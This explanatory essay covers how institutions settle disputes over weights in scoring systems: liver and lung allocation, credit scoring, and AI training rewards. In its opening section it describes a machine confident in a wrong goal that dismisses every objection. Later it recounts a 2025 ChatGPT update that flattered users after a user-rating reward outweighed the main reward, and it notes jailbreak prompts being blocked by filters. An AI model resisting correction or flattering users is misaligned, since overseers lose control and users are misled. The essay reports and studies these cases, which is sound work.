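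Designers could try to limit how much the machine learns, for example by making it believe that people's behaviour reveals little about the goal. But it would then have little reason to expect people to pursue the goal well, and so little reason to defer to them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that some uncertainty can survive anyway, because an action that is best under two goals cannot fully reveal which one a person has. Yudkowsky's argument still applies in that case, since the machine can average over both goals.

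The argument's force depends on whether the true goal is among those the machine considers possible. If it is, and the machine learns correctly, the fully updated machine's goal will roughly match what people want. If it isn't, the machine can become confident in a wrong goal and dismiss every objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is unsure of people's favourite colour but certain that they want the universe filled with paperclips.

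*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the system a separate reward for keeping its off switch working, rather than relying on uncertainty. The paper also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so an obedient system can still carry out harmful instructions.

These are very simple models. With an ordinary scoring model, the hospital or company that runs it, not the model itself, decides whether to follow the overseers. If its analysts treat every complaint about a missing criterion as human error, they are reasoning like the assistant that had no concept of a leak.

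### Separating facts from values

A natural compromise is to settle factual claims by evidence and leave value claims to the people accountable for them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what finding would change the objector's mind. If a doctor would drop the objection about asthma on learning that asthmatic patients did well at home, the claim is factual. It is a value claim when a committee member would count waiting time for a kidney even if it predicted nothing.

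The bail study shows how data can separate a difference in preference from a mistake in prediction. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and the algorithm would release only 70. Angelova and colleagues would compare the judge's 80 with the 80 that the algorithm rates safest. If 12 people in each group miss court or commit a new offence, the judge predicts as well as the algorithm but prefers to release more people. If 16 in the judge's group do so and 12 in the algorithm's, the judge has also predicted worse. Evidence can correct the poor predictions, but it can't show how many people a court should release.

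This works because the law tells bail judges which outcome to consider. Many disputes have no agreed outcome to consider, and their claims mix fact and value. For example, calling an answer harmful combines an estimate of how likely it is to cause an injury with a judgment of how bad that injury would be compared with refusing a legitimate request. If overseers consider the injury 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the chatbot should refuse when the probability of injury exceeds 1%. Researchers can estimate that probability and leave the choice of ratio to accountable people.

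Other mixed claims are harder to split. Whether a patient "needs" a liver, for example, depends on what counts as need. A blood test that predicts death does not measure severe itching, and leaving the itching out is a choice about values, though it may look like a technical one. Doctors know which symptoms they can measure reliably, and patients know what the symptoms feel like, so neither group can write a good definition alone.

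Values also affect how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that to accept a hypothesis, scientists must judge how serious a mistake would be. In the chatbot diagnosis, the users' ratings were compatible with a penalty of up to 0.8 points for dangerous answers. A statistician can calculate that limit, but deciding whether it is small enough to ignore requires a value judgment.

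The compromise therefore works best when people apply it to each part of a claim separately. If a part still mixes fact and value, the accountable people should consult those who know the evidence and those the decision affects, then write down the definition and the acceptable error before anyone fits the model.

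## How institutions have settled such disagreements

Disputes over a criterion usually end with a committee vote, a court ruling or a company's decision to change its model. Four cases differ in who decided, what evidence they used and how outsiders could object.

| Dispute | Who decided | Main evidence | How others could object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year limit in the UK liver score | Transplant clinicians, advised by statisticians | Registry data and simulations | Consultation, but no appeal for individual patients | The limit outlasted a 2015 warning and a 2022 revision |
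| Weights in the US lung score | A committee of the national transplant network | A public values exercise and simulations | Public comment, and a review board for individual patients | The network corrected one weakness after about six months |
| Secret credit scores in the EU | Judges | Individual refusals | Legal action | Applicants gained a right to a usable explanation |
| A ChatGPT update in April 2025 | OpenAI's staff | Automated tests and user ratings | Public complaints after release | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |

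### Who controls the UK liver score

Clinicians and statisticians chose the score's purpose before patients commented on its details. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group began comparing ways to offer livers in November 2013. Its task was to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit.

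In 2015 a patient group warned that a five-year cap would understate how much life young people gain from a transplant. The group also argued on moral grounds that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives, and that long waits harmed their careers and family prospects. Better data could have settled only the claim about years of life. Narayanan and colleagues, who reproduce the warning, could not establish why the cap survived, but suggest that the developers may not have recognised how severe its effect was.

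The Liver Advisory Group, which recommends changes to the scheme, consisted mainly of doctors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gave one vote to each transplant unit and one to a representative for children's transplants, and made majority decisions binding. Patients had no vote. Manas (2025) reports in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the health service has since recruited patient partners for all its organ advisory groups, and that meetings are now quorate only if they attend. This requirement gives patients a chance to object before a decision, but does not in itself give them a vote.

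Individual patients had even less influence. Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who found out about the score by accident. She learned that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She learned how the score treated age only from an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and critic of the score, had built with his team.

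### The liver revisions of 2022 and 2023

According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the committee monitoring the scheme noticed that liver cancer patients were receiving few offers, and the Liver Advisory Group agreed in November 2019 to review their access. The corrected estimates took effect almost three years later.

A working group chose the correction by simulating a year of offers under 14 versions of the score. NHS Blood and Transplant estimated the deaths and years of life under each:

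| Version | Deaths or removals because of worsening illness | Estimated patient-years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 49 | 4,086 |
| Updated score with all factors | 47 | 3,897 |
| Updated score with only statistically significant factors | 48 | 3,886 |

The group recommended the last version partly to be fair to cancer patients, even though the original score produced about 5% more years of life on the same measure.

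The simulations also tested the effect of a committee dropping weak criteria. Keeping only the statistically significant factors lost 11 patient-years, or 0.3%, and resulted in one more death or removal. That is a small loss for a simpler formula, although a significance test can also discard a rare but serious condition.

On 23 May 2023 the health service set the weight on inpatient status, which records whether a patient is in hospital, to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant. In its ninety-month review, NHS Blood and Transplant says the change followed discussion by the monitoring committee and a core group of the Liver Advisory Group, but gives no reason for it.

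Inpatient status was clearly related to risk. In the year of data used in the simulations, 12% of the inpatients on the list died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 4% of the outpatients. The committee may have worried that doctors could raise a patient's priority by keeping the patient in hospital. The United States once ranked liver patients partly by whether they were in hospital or intensive care, and later replaced that ranking with scores based on symptoms and blood tests. Alternatively, the committee may have thought the fitted weight had the wrong size or sign.

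The public description of the score adds to the confusion. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still lists inpatient status among the 16 patient characteristics in the formula, with no note that its weight is zero, although a footnote to the list explains that another characteristic, donor type, currently has no effect.

### The formal review of the liver scheme

In their joint statement of April 2025, the seven patient organisations also asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the health service to publish it in a form patients could understand. PSC Support reports that 103 people signed the statement in a week. It also advertised webinars for that September where patients could comment on the review's draft recommendations.

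According to PSC Support, which represents people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, the draft recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an immediate appeals process, a tool for calculating a patient's priority, and standard extra points for some diagnoses. PSC Support welcomed these changes but noted that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

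The charity also asked the health service to let transplant centres keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, at least until a new system had proved fair. Some doctors had used these livers to help patients who waited a long time under the national score. This let them informally override the score, but whether a patient could be helped this way depended on the centre and on which livers became available.

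By November 2025 statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In the bulletin for December 2025 and January 2026, ten years after the patient group's warning, Manas announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a critic of the score being replaced, was among the researchers who had exposed the cancer error in 2023. Mumford heads the health service's transplant statistics team.

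### How the US set its lung weights

The US transplant network began by asking people about their values. Its earlier lung score had replaced a system based on waiting time in 2005. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which the median wait fell from almost three years to less than 141 days and deaths on the list fell by 31%. That score gave survival without a transplant twice the weight of survival after one, and counted only one year of each.

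In March 2023 the network replaced it with a composite score of up to 100 points:

| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity, which can make a match harder to find | 5 each |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Travel and distance | 10 |

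The network invited patients, transplant professionals and members of the public to help inform these weights by comparing considerations two at a time, using the analytic hierarchy process. Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as later survival and four times as important as priority for children, and later survival twice as important as priority for children. Those ratios give weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. If the participant had instead called later survival and priority for children equally important, the answers would conflict, and the method would find compromise weights and measure how inconsistent the answers were.

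Such comparisons have the same weakness as any importance rating that doesn't state the range of each criterion. Besides considering the public's answers, the network's lung committee used simulations and an analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to see how different weights would affect deaths and access to transplants. It then put its proposal out for public comment.

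The score still needed a correction. Patients with blood type O can accept only type O lungs, but patients with other blood types can often use those lungs too. The old system offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type, whereas the new one relied on points. After the change, patients with type O received transplants less often, so in September 2023 the network gave them more points.

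The episode shows why a published weight can mislead. Five points was the maximum for blood type, and a separate scale determined how many each patient received. Monitoring results by blood type revealed a problem that was not visible in the list of weights.

### Explaining a refusal of credit

US law gives refused borrowers information about the decision but no say over the weights. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, those reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if a different reason would sound more sensible.

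One accepted way for a lender to choose the reasons it gives in a rejection letter is to find the criteria on which the applicant's points fell furthest below those of applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant loses 20 points for heavy card use, 12 for a short credit history and 0.2 for low savings. The letter will list card use and credit history. If savings has almost no weight, it will never be among the main reasons, so applicants will not learn from the letter that the lender ignores it.

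European courts have moved towards requiring explanations that could reveal when a model gives a criterion almost no weight. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, supplied scores to lenders and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the rules can apply to the bureau even when the lender issues the refusal.

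In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had actually used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

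Such an explanation could show an applicant that doubling her savings would have made no difference. She could then ask why, though the ruling does not oblige the lender to give savings more weight. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further. For loans within its scope, an applicant assessed by automated processing can ask for a human to explain and review the assessment.

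SCHUFA has also designed a simpler score with 12 published criteria, including the age of a person's oldest credit card and the time spent at the current address. The points add up to a total between 100 and 999, so people can check the calculation. They can also learn how to raise their score without becoming more likely to repay, for example by keeping an old card they no longer need.

Many lenders let staff override the score. In a low-side override, a loan officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and in a high-side override, the officer rejects one who passed. If a US lender rejects an applicant who passed, Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons from the officer's assessment, not from the score. If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

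When a lender approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff (a low-side override), it can check the decision by tracking repayments. It can't do this when it refuses an applicant who scored above the cutoff (a high-side override), because no loan is made. Overrides can also let prejudice back into lending decisions, so US bank examiners look for unexplained differences between groups.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

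In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A new reward can outweigh the main one even if the main reward's weight stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a candid one on the main reward but 0.6 points more on user ratings. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weight on user ratings rises to 2, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

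OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 25 April because of the favourable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and began restoring the previous version three days later.

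The company then said it would start formally approving a model's behaviour before each release and treating problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release.

These changes gave the testers' objections more weight, but OpenAI still decided whether an objection was serious enough. The expert testers were right in this case, but that does not prove they usually are. To find out, a company would have to record testers' concerns about every release, including those that turned out well.

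### Rule-based rewards and their successors

OpenAI had earlier tried to make written safety rules directly influence training. In the rule-based rewards method of Mu and colleagues, a language model checked each answer against short statements, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user, and the results served as safety features. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels.

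The method let developers change a policy by rewriting the rules and refitting a few weights instead of collecting new human labels. But scores on the safety rules were still added to the helpfulness score, so the rules' weights had to be large enough to outweigh any gain in helpfulness. The method also works better for qualities that people can break down into simple statements than for the quality of an essay.

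Later work relied more on the policy itself. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to reason about the text of the safety policy before answering. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, multiplied the safety score by the helpfulness score instead of adding the two. As with the product formula for drugs, an answer that scores zero for safety then gets no reward, however helpful it is. This safeguard depends on the judge, because a dangerous answer that gets full marks for safety keeps its whole reward for helpfulness.

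### What each remedy costs

Institutions that decide a weight is wrong have five main remedies.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the cases | Reviewers' time | The new labels contain the reviewers' own mistakes |
| Change the target | Longer follow-up or a new kind of outcome data | Old cases no longer resemble new ones |
| Set a minimum weight | Some accuracy on the original target | Other criteria can still outweigh it |
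| Put a veto outside the score | Good cases rejected by mistake | The test misses violations |
| Drop the criterion and publish the reasons | Any information that only this criterion carried | Conditions change and the criterion becomes useful again |

Relabelling is slow when each case needs a careful reading. If three reviewers spend five minutes each on 10,000 chatbot answers, the work takes 2,500 hours. Reviewers can save time by concentrating on cases where the criterion matters, but their labels will not represent ordinary use unless the developer adjusts for that selection.

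Changing the target to something closer to what the overseers want can require older data. To observe 15-year survival after a liver transplant, statisticians need patients who had the operation at least 15 years ago. Many of those patients had hepatitis C before highly effective drugs for it existed, so a forecast based on their survival could be wrong for patients today.

A weight set by hand can also be too high. The main US liver score, MELD, measures how urgently a patient needs a transplant. The transplant network gave liver cancer patients extra points because the score did not reflect the severity of their disease. Dale and colleagues cite a study in which patients with these points survived better after a transplant than other patients, and they call for reviewing such points to avoid overcorrection. Better survival after a transplant does not prove that the points are too high,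 because MELD is meant to prevent deaths on the waiting list.

A correction works better when someone has found out why the weight is wrong. MELD relied partly on creatinine, the kidney marker. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore lower creatinine, so the score understated how ill they were. A 2023 version added 1.33 points for women, along with other changes. Its accuracy in ranking patients by their risk of death within 90 days rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.869, and an early study estimated that it would prevent at least 20 deaths a year on the waiting list.

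Vetoes are already common in transplantation. The UK liver score ranks only patients who weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor, however much benefit it would predict for anyone else. The scheme also offers about one liver in ten, chosen at random, to a separate list of patients with conditions such as severe itching, ranked by waiting time. This quota gives them a chance they might not get under a survival score, but some of those livers could have added more years of life if given to other patients.

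A separate filter can block a language model's answer after the model has written it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that such filters cut the success rate of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Developers can update a filter without retraining the model, but the filter does not make the model itself more likely to write safe answers.

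Dropping a criterion can greatly change individual decisions while barely affecting overall accuracy. An index of the risk that a donated kidney will fail formerly multiplied the estimated risk by about 1.2 if the donor was Black. Dale and colleagues describe an analysis of 66,987 transplants in which removing that factor lowered the index's ranking accuracy only from 0.640 to 0.639. In a smaller study, replacing race with a test for variants of a gene linked to kidney disease moved about 85% of kidneys from Black donors into a lower-risk category.

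The US network removed race from its kidney donor index in 2024. Because its reasons are public, researchers can test them by checking whether recipients of kidneys from Black donors do worse than the new index predicts. They cannot test the UK decision on inpatient status this way without knowing what problem the committee meant to solve.
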